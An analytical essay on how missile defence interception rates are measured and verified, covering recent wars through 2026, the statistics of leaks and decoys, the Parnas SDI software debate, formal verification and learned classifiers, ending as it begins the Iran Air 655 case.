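During the 2014 Gaza war, Israel reported that Iron Dome had intercepted about 735 rockets, or about 90% of those it tried to intercept. Those interceptions amounted to about 16% of the roughly 4,500 rockets and mortar shells that Palestinian groups had fired. The two percentages are compatible because Iron Dome doesn't fire at rockets heading for open ground. Armstrong (2026), an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, estimates that less than a third of the rockets in Israel's earlier conflicts with Gaza were accurate enough to need intercepting.

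Postol challenged the 90% figure. Iron Dome's interceptor explodes near a rocket and sprays it with fragments. A Gaza rocket carries its warhead at the front, and most of the rest is a motor tube that is empty by the time of interception. Postol argued that the fragments can reliably set off the warhead only if the interceptor meets the rocket nearly head-on. In videos from 2012 and 2014, he saw many curved contrails that suggested interceptors were approaching from the side or from behind. He concluded that the true rate might be 5% or lower, and attributed Israel's low death toll to sirens and shelters.

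Uzi Rubin, who once ran Israel's missile defence organisation, was among those who rejected the claim, based on phone videos, that nearly all the intercepted rockets kept working warheads. A phone video flattens a three-dimensional encounter, and the viewer usually does not know where the camera or the rocket was. If the claim were true, hundreds more rockets should have exploded in Israeli towns.

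In a 2018 study, Armstrong used casualties and property damage instead of contrails to estimate that Iron Dome destroyed between 59% and 75% of the threatening rockets in 2014, and a much smaller share in 2012. His method depends on how much damage an average unopposed rocket would have done, which he had to infer from earlier conflicts. Damage is still better evidence than contrails, because people report it and file claims for it when a rocket explodes in a town. His estimates suggest that the official rate was too high and that Postol's was much too low.

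### Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024

On 13 April 2024, Iran fired more than 200 drones and between 110 and 130 ballistic missiles at Israel. An Israeli military spokesman said the defenders had intercepted 99% of them. Fetter and Wright estimated the rate for the ballistic missiles alone. US officials had told journalists that about half the missiles failed on their own, which leaves 50 to 70 that threatened Israel. Nine or ten hit the ground at or near their targets, so the defence stopped 80% to 87% of those. Aircraft shot down almost all the drones. If the drones and the failed missiles are included, 97% of everything Iran fired did not get through.

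Iran fired only ballistic missiles on 1 October 2024. At least 32 hit Nevatim, an air base in the desert, but Israel may have saved its interceptors for populated areas. Fetter and Wright therefore focused on the area around Tel Aviv, where the defenders would probably have tried to intercept every missile. They counted descending missiles in a video filmed from Amman in Jordan, compared the count with reported impacts, and estimated that no more than 80% to 86% of the missiles were intercepted.

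Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* uses the same video to estimate how many missiles were intercepted in space. Israeli radars had detected 180 missiles, and 165 appeared over Israel, so at most 15 were intercepted on the way. The video shows 18 Israeli interceptors climbing, and the US Navy said it had fired about a dozen, for a total of about 30. If the defenders aimed each interceptor at a different missile, they succeeded half the time. If they sent two at each of 15 missiles, they stopped every missile they engaged. The author thinks the second possibility is more likely but calls it a guess. For the lower layers of defence, he finds an interception rate of about 80% around Tel Aviv and 65% at Nevatim.

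Analysts of these attacks disagree widely about how likely a single interceptor is to destroy its target. Fetter and Wright calculate a probability of 55% to 60%, assuming Israel fired two interceptors at each missile. A 2025 commentary, *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the “12-Day War”?*, puts it at 80% to 90% for Israel's Arrow interceptors. If the commentary assumed one interceptor per missile, that would roughly account for the gap. Neither government has said how many interceptors it fired at each target, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer.

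Even the number of hits is uncertain. The Arms Control Wonk count is about 45 impacts in the October attack. Officials told Ari Cicurel of JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US–Israeli military cooperation, that about 100 missiles struck Israeli bases. Some of these may have left no crater visible in public images, or the officials may have counted differently. If the officials are right, more than half of the 180 missiles got through, many of them because Israel chose not to intercept them.

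### The twelve-day war of June 2025

*Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025) gives the fullest public figures for any missile war. Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days, and Israeli officials judged that 532 of them threatened Israeli territory. Israel and the United States engaged 322 and intercepted 273. Another 49 hit populated areas, infrastructure or bases.

Cicurel reports a success rate of 85% (273 out of 322). The defenders intercepted 51% of the missiles judged threatening and 48% of those launched. About 91% of the missiles launched did no damage to anything on his list.

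The figure of 322 missiles engaged is probably just the sum of the 273 interceptions and the 49 damaging hits. If it were a separate count, the exact match would mean that every missile the interceptors missed hit something important, and that no missile they ignored did. If it is the sum, it leaves out missiles that the interceptors missed but that landed in empty fields, and the real interception rate per engagement would be below 85%.

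Israel's defence ministry announced a similar percentage, which Binnie, in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*, reports as a share of the missiles that Iran launched. That would mean more than 490 interceptions, whereas Cicurel gives 273. The ministry probably meant a share of the missiles that Israel tried to intercept.

Cicurel also estimates that US forces fired more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, an Army system that works high in the atmosphere and just above it, and about 80 from ships. He thinks this was almost 70% of all the interceptors used. That implies a total of roughly 330, or about one for each missile engaged, and a success rate of about 83% per interceptor. These figures are hard to reconcile with the common practice of firing two or more interceptors at a target, which Cicurel himself describes. He probably underestimates Israel's share.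 Arms Control Wonk counted at least 39 THAAD interceptors and 34 of Israel's Arrow 3 in videos, but the cameras missed many launches.

The defence appears to have let a larger share of missiles through as the war went on. According to Newser, which summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of JINSA's data, 8% of Iran's missiles hit in the first half of the war and 16% in the second. Officials told the Journal that Iran had moved to more advanced missiles, and Israel Hayom (2025) presented the rise as evidence that Iran had learned to exploit gaps in the defence. The data do not separate missiles that interceptors missed from missiles that Israel allowed to fall on open ground. Israel had reason to let more fall there as its interceptor stocks ran down, so some of the increase may reflect rationing.

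Only two of roughly 1,100 drones got into Israel. Israel and its partners shot down about 630, somewhat more than half, and the rest failed or crashed on the way.

### Ukraine's Patriots and manoeuvring missiles

In 2025, Russia altered some of its ballistic missiles so that they could change course late in flight. A Patriot battery steers its interceptor towards the point where it is predicted to meet the missile. If the missile swerves or dives steeply in its last seconds, that point moves, and the interceptor must turn hard enough to follow. Fetter and Wright explain that at low altitude the result depends largely on whether the missile or the interceptor can manoeuvre better.

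The Pentagon's inspector general, citing US military intelligence, reported in August 2025 that Ukrainian crews were struggling with these changes. On 28 June they shot down one of seven ballistic missiles, and on 9 July they brought down or suppressed seven of 13. In October the Financial Times published figures for a longer period, which the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, had compiled from Ukrainian air force reports. The share of ballistic missiles intercepted fell from 37% in August to 6% in September.

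These percentages cover missiles fired at any part of Ukraine, which has only enough Patriots to protect a few places, so they do not measure Patriot's accuracy. If Russia shifted its attacks from Kyiv to towns with no battery nearby, the national rate would fall even if every Patriot worked as well as before. A shortage of interceptors would have the same effect. The manoeuvres probably explain part of the drop, but the national rate cannot show how much.

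Better data exist, but few people can see them. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, confirms that Patriot, the Army's main missile defence system, has been used in Ukraine's defence. But it says it has no access to the Army data it would need to assess how the system performed.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began an air war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired back at more than a dozen countries. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) reports that Iran launched roughly 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles in about four weeks, and puts the overall interception rate above 90%.

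The United Arab Emirates initially published unusually detailed counts. According to Janes, it reported 137 ballistic missiles on the first day and said it had destroyed 132, while the other five fell into the sea. After two days, it had intercepted 152 of 165, according to Middle East Eye. By 3 March, according to a list published by Reuters (2026), the defence ministry had detected 186 and intercepted 172, while 13 had fallen into the sea and one had landed on Emirati territory.

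The 172 interceptions are 92% of the missiles detected, or 99% if one excludes the 13 that fell into the sea. The Emirates claimed 99% for missiles as of 10 March, according to Armstrong, so it was probably excluding them. That is reasonable if those missiles were going to miss anyway, but 99% is too high if some were aimed at a port and an interceptor failed to stop them.

One can also estimate a success rate per interceptor. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cites the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann as assuming that about 2.5 interceptors were fired at each missile, or roughly 410 at the first 165. Those interceptors destroyed 152 missiles, a rate of about 37%. Many would have arrived after another had already destroyed the target, so the low rate would not mean that they were inaccurate. It does help explain why a defence that stops more than nine missiles in ten can run out of interceptors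 within weeks.

Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) reports that the Emirates became less forthcoming after about ten days, and one expert suggested this was for operational security. According to Janes's account of 17 March, the ministry said its defences had "engaged" ten more missiles. Engaging a missile does not necessarily mean destroying it, as the Army's explanation of Bush's figure had shown in 1992. Fainberg and Fadlon studied the Emirates' defences for Tel Aviv University after the ceasefire of 8 April. They relied on the ministry's releases and other public data, and they acknowledge that wartime conditions limited what they could get.

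Israel's reported interception rate was 92% over the first four weeks, when it faced about 450 missiles. Armstrong notes that at least nine large warheads and 150 cluster bomblets nevertheless hit populated areas. According to Cicurel, more than half of the missiles fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, each of which scatters 24 to 80 bomblets high above the ground. An interceptor must hit the missile in space to be sure of stopping all the bomblets. A later hit destroys the missile but may still let bomblets fall on a town, and officials can count it as a success.

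Over the first two weeks, 3% of the missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. Between 13 and 22 March, about 27% did. Cicurel attributes most of this rise to cluster warheads and to Israel's decision not to try to intercept every bomblet, which officials acknowledged on 19 March. On 21 March, however, the defence tried several times to intercept two missiles with large warheads and failed. They hit the towns of Dimona and Arad and injured nearly 200 people.

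Cicurel's regional totals suggest that drones were about as likely to get through as ballistic missiles, although he writes that drones evaded interception at higher rates. He counts more than 180 drone hits and more than 90 missile hits, which is roughly 5% of the drones and 6% of the missiles Iran launched. On these numbers, drones did more damage because Iran launched well over twice as many of them. The hit rate was much higher against ships in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, where 14 of 26 known projectiles hit. Few ships had a battery close enough to protect them.

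Deaths per missile are a cruder measure, but they do not depend on how an interception is defined. Armstrong calculates about 4.1 deaths in Israel for every hundred missiles arriving, compared with 5.1 in the 2025 war. The rate was highest in the third week, when Iran was firing far fewer missiles than at the start. Shelters and warhead sizes affect the rate as much as interceptors do, but it is no evidence that the defence became more effective as the attacks diminished.

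The Israeli rates partly reflect American performance. US forces fired far more high-end interceptors in Israel's defence than Israel did, according to defence department assessments described in The Philadelphia Inquirer. This had depleted US stocks by the time fighting resumed in the summer. In July, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 for THAAD. CSIS judged the interception rates high "though not perfect". According to its analysis, as reported in OPB's *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (2026), American forces might start to fire fewer interceptors at each incoming weapon. The share of missiles they stop would then fall even if the interceptors worked as well as before.

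Rationing also makes the rates harder to interpret. A US official told Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, that the military lets some missiles through when no American lives are at risk. On 28 July, US Central Command announced that it had intercepted every missile in an attack on American forces that day (Finley, 2026). That may well be true of one attack, but averaging such announcements over the summer would require knowing how many missiles the defenders chose to ignore and whether Central Command counted them.

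### Combat records and test records

War produces far more data than testing. In June 2025, Israel and the United States intercepted more ballistic missiles in 12 days than all the US hit-to-kill programs combined had hit in their tests up to 2021. Attackers also do things that test planners might not think of. Iran changed its warheads and the timing of its salvos, and it used drones to damage the radars the defence relied on. Combat exposes crews to fatigue, dwindling stocks and airspace full of friendly aircraft. DOT&E describes the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real engagements as "highly valuable", because it has led to better software and shown what future tests should include.

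Tests show much more clearly than combat whether each shot hit. The agency knows what it launched as a target and how many interceptors it fired, and instruments on the range record where they met, so nobody has to infer the result from craters or contrails. The agency can also repeat a test after changing one thing, such as the software or the type of decoy. Armies often have at least some of the same information about shots fired in war, but they have military reasons to keep it secret and political reasons to publish the most flattering percentage.

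Nobody has ever tried to intercept an intercontinental missile in war, so the only evidence of how well defences work against one comes from tests. The missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024 carried no decoys, and Russian, Chinese and North Korean long-range missiles travel more than twice as fast, so Fetter and Wright argue that Israel's results are no evidence of how well the United States could be defended. They are right about the interceptors, but Israel's experience may still be useful for judging how well a network of radars and command posts keeps working during a large raid.

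Engineers normally fill such a gap with simulations checked against both kinds of data. The Missile Defense Agency was building a digital model of its whole system for this purpose, but it removed the funding in fiscal year 2024 and had not restored it a year later. DOT&E believes nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a model.

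## What would near-perfect accuracy mean, and could anyone verify it?

A defence that stops nine in ten conventional missiles can save many lives. A defence against nuclear warheads must meet a higher standard, because a single warhead exploding over a large city could kill a million people. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that a defence against nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles gives decisive protection "only once it is nearly perfect". The interception rate required depends on the size of the attack, and it is usually far higher than flight tests can confirm.

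### Leaks from a large attack

Let *p* be the chance that the defence destroys a given warhead, counting every interceptor fired at it, and let *N* be the number of warheads. On average, *N*(1 − *p*) warheads get through. If the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others, the chance that none gets through is *p*ᴺ, because the defence must destroy every one.

At 99% against 300 warheads, three get through on average. The chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

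| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average leaks from 10 | Chance of stopping all 10 | Average leaks from 300 | Chance of stopping all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 30 | almost zero |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

A 99% effective defence is therefore very good against a small attack but poor against a large one. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300 warheads, a defence could miss only about one in 2,850. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, a US Air Force captain, calculates that ten out of 10,000 nuclear missiles would get through a defence that is 99.9% effective.

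### Extra shots and shared faults

No interceptor for long-range missiles has come close to 99% on its own, so the defender fires several at each warhead. The earlier formula for two independent shots extends to any number. If each shot succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *n* shots succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.57, close to the ground-based midcourse system's record in tests, one shot misses 43% of the time and four shots all miss 3.4% of the time (0.43⁴). Four shots would therefore give 97%, and eight would give 99.9%.

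The American Physical Society points out that firing several interceptors at each target gives near-perfect accuracy only if the interceptors fail for independent reasons. They might instead suffer a common-cause failure, such as a shared design flaw or a radar error that sends them all towards the wrong place.

Suppose a shared fault ruins 5% of engagements, however many interceptors are fired. For the overall single-shot chance to remain 0.57, each interceptor must succeed 60% of the time in the other 95% of engagements, since 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Four shots then succeed with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.4⁴), which is 0.93, and no number of shots can raise this above 0.95. Against 300 warheads, the drop from 97% to 93% raises the average number that get through from about 10 to 22.

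A shared fault could also affect a whole attack at once, which the average number of leaks would not show. Against ten warheads, with four shots at each, an average of 0.74 warheads get through whether the fault strikes engagements separately or all together. If it strikes them separately, the defence stops all ten warheads 46% of the time. If it strikes them together, the defence stops all ten 73% of the time but stops none in one attack out of 20.

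Firing four interceptors at everything is also expensive. A defender can instead fire one, check the result, and fire again only after a miss, a method known as shoot-look-shoot. If each shot has an independent 57% chance of destroying the warhead, allowing up to four shots gives a 97% chance overall and uses an average of 1.7 interceptors per warhead, provided there is time and the check is reliable. According to the American Physical Society, nobody has tested the midcourse system this way. The system's experimental satellite sensors are meant to confirm a kill by detecting the flash of impact. They might distinguish a heavy warhead from a light balloon, but it is less clear that they could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the rocket.

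### Telling warheads from decoys

If the defence mistakes a decoy for the warhead, every interceptor in the salvo can go to the wrong object. This is the most worrying common-cause failure in midcourse defence. The warhead is about a metre long and travels through space with the rocket's last stage, bits of insulation, other debris and any decoys the attacker has added.

Discrimination relies on measurements such as how strongly an object reflects radar, how warm it appears to an infrared sensor, and how it spins or tumbles. An attacker can make decoys that resemble the warhead, or change the warhead's appearance so that it doesn't match what the defender expects. The kill vehicle has little time to tell the warhead from the decoys on its own. Its infrared sensor detects the objects about a minute before impact, but they remain points of light until the last few seconds. Its computer compares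 them with a stored prediction of how the warhead will look.

Poor discrimination also uses up interceptors. The American Physical Society says the midcourse system would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. The system has 44, enough to fire four at each of 11 objects. In its study, the society considers an attack by ten North Korean missiles. If each missile carried one warhead and one convincing decoy, firing four interceptors at each of the 20 objects would take 80.

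With nine convincing decoys per missile, there would be 100 objects. The defender could fire one interceptor at each of 44 of them, chosen at random. A warhead would then have a 44% chance of being among the targets and a 25% chance of being destroyed, so seven or eight of the ten would leak. Even interceptors that never missed would let through between five and six on average. (The attacks and decoy counts are invented, and real decoys would vary in quality.)

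The planned Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which lets the defender attack more objects but does not show which one is the warhead. A 2012 National Academies study recommended rebuilding the system around radars that could watch the objects for longer, better communication with the kill vehicle, and shoot-look-shoot (checking whether one interceptor hit before firing another). The Pentagon has mostly chosen smaller improvements, including a new radar in Alaska.

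The American Physical Society considers the discrimination problem unsolved and expects the system's capability to remain low for 15 years. It says the system may provide some protection against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures, a view close to the Pentagon test office's. The larger disagreement is about how good North Korea's decoys are, and there is little public evidence. In a 1999 estimate that the society cites, US intelligence expected new missile powers to have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. In June 2024, North Korea tested what it called a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video indicates that the test probably failed. If an attacker has never flown its decoys, neither side can be sure whether they will work.

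Intercepting a missile in another phase of flight avoids part of the problem. The air strips away light decoys near the end, but only in about the last ten seconds. To hit the missile before it releases the decoys, a defence in orbit would need at least 1,600 interceptors for one of North Korea's solid-fuel missiles, and about 16,000 for ten launched together. These estimates, also from the American Physical Society, assume that the system fires almost automatically.

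### When most alarms are false

A system can detect nearly every attacker and still be wrong about most of the objects it reports as hostile. Suppose it follows 100,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 0.1% of the others.

1. It flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks, on average.
2. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless tracks, which is about 100.
3. Of roughly 110 alarms, 9.9 are real, or about 9%.

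The system has still classified 99.9% of all tracks correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure as its accuracy. A system that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.99%, even though it would miss all 10 attackers.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 harmless tracks, and for 99%, to one in a million. This example assumes more harmless objects per hostile one than there were in the 2003 Iraq war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a Defense Science Board estimate of "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy" for that war. With the war's sortie and missile counts, the example's original error rates would make about 18% of alarms real.

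A 9% chance that an alarm is real might still justify firing. By the threshold from the first section, the crew should hold fire if a false engagement and a leak do equal harm. If a leak is 99 times as harmful, the crew should fire even though about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and the system raises an alarm only when both detect an attack. The expected number of false alarms falls from 100 to 0.1, and about 99% of alarms are real, but the system misses about 2% of attackers instead of 1%. If both sensors depend on the same faulty data, the second may only repeat the first one's mistake.

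Intercontinental attack is the extreme case because none has ever taken place, so every alarm of one has been false. Borning (1987) recounts that North America's early-warning centre mistakenly reported Soviet missiles on several occasions. A higher detection rate would not have prevented these false alarms.

### How many tests would it take?

Showing with 95% confidence that a defence works at least 99% of the time takes 299 tests without a failure. A defence with a true success rate of exactly 99% passes *n* tests in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 tests, and a worse defence is less likely to pass them all. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence takes about 2,995 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number needed to show 99% rises from 299 to 473.

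The midcourse system has had 20 intercept tests in about 25 years. At that pace, 299 tests would take more than 370 years. Even at five a year, which is about how often the US Navy tests its Trident submarine missile, they would take 60 years. The American Physical Society puts the cost of each intercept test at $200 million to $300 million, so 299 would cost between $60 billion and $90 billion. The upper figure is about what the society expects the entire system to cost.

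Even if all 20 tests had succeeded, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the system works at least 86% of the time. By one count, 12 of the 20 actually succeeded, so the true success rate under test conditions could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

Shared faults are even harder to measure. In the earlier example, one interceptor succeeded 57% of the time with or without a common-cause fault. Tests with a single interceptor would give the same results in both cases, even though four shots would have a 97% chance of success without the fault and 93% with it. Only salvo tests can reveal the difference, and the midcourse system's tests include just one. A fault that affects 5% of engagements also has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 tests.

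All these calculations assume that the tests resemble an attack. According to the American Physical Society, the midcourse system's successful intercepts all took place with the target sunlit against a dark background. When the agency included decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. As of 2021, no flight test had included complex countermeasures. A run of 299 successes in such tests would show 99% reliability only against a sunlit target with recognisable decoys, at a time the defender had chosen.

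Software changes also complicate verification, because test results strictly apply only to the version tested. DOT&E notes that the Missile Defense Agency and its partners keep updating THAAD's software in response to real attacks, and that these updates should go through operational testing. Most updates presumably improve the system, but Adams reports estimates that fixing a known software error introduces a new one between 5% and 50% of the time.

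False alarms are much easier to count than leaks. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in a million takes about three million harmless tracks without an error, and radars record enormous numbers of tracks in peacetime. A manufacturer can run the software on these recordings without firing anything. But peacetime traffic may not resemble traffic in a war, when friendly aircraft may be damaged, off course or flying with a broken transponder.

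### What simulation can add

Range-safety rules prevent the agency from flying targets along the routes real missiles would take to the United States while all the system's working radars and satellites track them, so much of the evidence for the whole system must come from simulation. A simulator can feed artificial radar data to the actual fire-control software and vary the number of missiles, their timing, and the faults in the defence. It can run thousands of attacks for less than the cost of one flight test, and it may reveal a fault that occurs once in several thousand engagements.

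A simulation contains only the faults, decoys and tactics that someone has put into it or allowed it to generate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its model of the enemy's decoys is so wrong that the defence would fail against the real ones. Even a million successful runs cannot then justify more than about 90% confidence in the defence, because they all rely on the same model.

The American Physical Society cites a 2018 finding by government auditors that the Missile Defense Agency's simulations used optimistic models of the midcourse system and a simplified battlefield. The agency had developed the threat models itself, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. DOT&E reported more recently that independent reviewers are accrediting models faster, but still lack an accredited model of Patriot and a validated model of the debris that an interception leaves behind. Debris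 matters because a later interceptor may have to find its target among the fragments.

DOT&E also wants more use of targets whose characteristics testers can change step by step. Such tests would show how far a threat could differ from the expected one before the defence failed, which is more useful than a long series of successes against the expected threat alone.

### The Parnas debate

In March 1983, President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to put sensors and weapons in orbit, controlled by an enormous computer network. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on real-time programs for military aircraft, joined the panel advising SDI on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

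Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If the load on a bridge increases slightly, the bridge normally bends slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and estimate the effects of loads in between. But a tiny change in a program's input can change its behaviour greatly, because it may make the program run a different branch of the code. Large programs have far too many possible states to test them all.

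Parnas argues that programmers get round this by trial and error. They release a program when the rate of new errors has dropped to an acceptable level, then keep fixing it as people use it. He describes programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and notes about debugging written on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The first realistic test of a defence against a full nuclear attack would be the war itself, which would be too short for programmers to fix the errors it revealed.

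The programmers of a missile defence system could not specify exactly what it should do, because they would not know what decoys the enemy would use, how many targets there would be, or which of their own sensors and communication links would survive. Even a carefully written program is of little use if its specification is wrong.

Parnas's claim was mostly about trust, although he also wrote that he could not build the system himself even with unlimited resources. "We wouldn't trust the system if we did build it," he told The New York Times (1985). He put the reason most simply in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), writing that nobody could verify the software's correctness through actual use.

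Some replies addressed whether anyone could build it. Adams quotes Frederick Brooks, a prominent computer scientist, as seeing no reason why existing software engineering could not produce what SDI needed. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft letter to two members of Congress in the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, maintains that no law of computer science prevents a large program from being reliable. It says that many programs contain emergency procedures too dangerous to test for real, and that programmers have ways of making these reliable. The draft recommends simulated environments harsher than the real one and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It adds that the attacker's decoys also depend on software that is hard to debug, and that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack.

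Its main example is AT&T's electronic telephone switching, a program of about ten million instructions. The draft says the program worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. But designers and maintainers at AT&T's Bell Labs wrote in a letter to Congress, which Adams quotes, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the telephone network, despite rigorous tests. Telephone engineers also have stable requirements, fairly predictable traffic and the chance to repair faults at modest cost, none of which a missile defence has.

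The most substantial reply came from the panel Parnas had left. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepts that nobody could test the whole defence short of war, and criticises the contractors' designs for requiring overly complicated software. It proposes dividing the defence into small battle groups that could fight with little central coordination. Engineers could test each group and infer how the whole would perform, much as the military assesses its nuclear force by testing individual missiles. In the study group's rough simulations, letting weapon platforms choose their own targets during the boost phase required only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination.

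This is a good engineering answer to part of the problem, because an error in one group need not disable the others. But we can infer the whole system's reliability from that of its groups only if they fail independently, just as the calculation for four shots requires independence. If every group runs the same discrimination software, one unexpected decoy can fool them all. The study group recommends different suppliers with different hardware and software. This should reduce shared programming errors, but the suppliers may all still lack the same information about the enemy. The groups also still need some coordination during the midcourse phase, and the study group concedes that the software for this would be hard to test except by simulation.

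The Eastport Study Group and Parnas disagreed partly because they were judging the software against different goals. The group did not expect the early versions to be near-perfect, but thought they could be worth having if they made a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. Parnas was judging the software against Reagan's much more ambitious goal.

When Brooks asked how good was good enough, Parnas replied that "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is". In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas, finding no way to ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically in its first battle. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed the critics, including the office.

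Crews have since used regional defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome in several wars, and engineers have corrected the software between attacks. Parnas thought SDI would lack these opportunities, so his objection is much weaker for regional systems than for defence against intercontinental missiles, which has never been used in combat. The Golden Dome plans may revive the problem that worried the Eastport Study Group, because they call for command software that combines many kinds of sensors and weapons. Testing each part separately reveals less about the whole system when the parts depend heavily on one another.

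### What proofs and AI tools can settle

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. It is stronger than testing because it does not depend on trying the right cases. By 1985, Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs well under 500 lines. He also distrusted long proofs that only their author had read.

Both objections are now much weaker. In 2009, an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Since 2025, AI tools have become able to write very long formal proofs and much of the code. A relatively small checking program can examine every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the whole proof. Verifying millions of lines of military software would still be a huge task, especially with old code and many computers running at once,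 but size alone no longer rules it out.

For a missile defence, engineers could reasonably hope to prove statements such as these:

- The software never sends a launch command while the launchers are disabled.
- A calculation always finishes before its deadline, on hardware with known timing.
- A timing error never exceeds a stated limit, however long the computer has been running.

The last of these properties would cover the kind of clock error that contributed to the Patriot failure at Dhahran, but only if the proof included it and someone chose a safe limit.

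No comparable proof can establish that the object under attack is a warhead, because the program receives only radar echoes and infrared readings. A programmer might specify that anything within certain limits of size, temperature and motion counts as a warhead, and a proof could then guarantee that the program applies those limits correctly. But the verified program would still treat any balloon within those limits as a warhead.

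Parnas anticipated much of this in his essay on automatic programming, in which people write a specification and a computer produces the program. He argued that people make mistakes in specifications too, and that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one for SDI. AI can help by looking for contradictions, suggesting forgotten cases and inventing attacks for the simulator, but it cannot deduce from the code what decoys another country has kept secret. The attacker may use similar tools to look for weaknesses.

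AI might also shorten repair times. If the first interceptor missed, a tool could conceivably find a fault and propose a correction during the warhead's 20-minute midcourse flight. The crew would then have to decide whether to install untested software during a nuclear attack. Verified limits on what the correction could change would help, but they would not show that the corrected software would recognise the next warhead.

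### Learned classifiers and an adversary who chooses the inputs

Parnas distrusted the AI of his day because its programmers kept adding rules of thumb until nobody could predict the result. Machine-learned classifiers create a related problem because nobody writes their rules. ARI, a US group that works on AI policy, said in April 2026 that such a model may perform well on familiar data and then fail without warning on different data. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston that might perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Engineers call this kind of change in the data "distribution shift".

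Missile-defence classifiers are especially likely to face targets unlike those in their training data. Engineers can train them on their own test missiles, observations of foreign launches, and simulations, but they have no recordings of an actual intercontinental attack. Another country can also save its best decoys for a war, so that they never appear in the training data.

An adversary also undermines the calculations of how many tests are needed, because they assume random inputs and the adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises 990 out of 1,000 equally common kinds of object and fails on the other ten, so that it is 99% accurate in random tests. An attacker who discovers one of the ten can put it on every missile, and the classifier's accuracy in that attack is zero.

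Written rules also have this weakness, since a missile can fly just below a known speed threshold, but an engineer can usually find the gaps in a modest set of rules. Finding all the blind spots in a large neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, is much harder. Researchers can sometimes prove that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes by less than a specified amount. Such a proof is useful against noise, but it may be of little use against a decoy with a different shape or coating, whose measurements can differ from the training examples by much more than that amount.

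The defender can reduce the risk in several ways. Keeping the classifier secret makes its weaknesses harder to find, though an enemy can still watch tests and combat. A separate red team can try to fool it before an enemy does. The software can also report that an object is unfamiliar instead of forcing it into a category. But someone must then decide how to handle these objects, since firing at all of them may exhaust the interceptors and ignoring them may let a warhead through.

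ARI wants Congress to require documentation of each military AI system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the government awards a contract. This would at least let a buyer see how far the tested conditions differ from the expected ones. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* recommends recording, for each automated decision, what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it scored, and which version of the model was running. Investigators could then tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data. In a regional war that lasts for weeks, engineers could use those records to correct the classifier before the next attack, but after a large nuclear attack the records would probably come too late to help.

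## What has gone wrong when the wrong target was chosen, or the right one missed?

Official inquiries have reconstructed several failed engagements in detail, one almost second by second. In four of the cases below, American crews shot at an airliner or friendly aircraft. In another, a battery never fired at the missile that killed 28 soldiers. Software was the main cause of some failures, but in the deadliest, the computer had the right data and the crew misread it.

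### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

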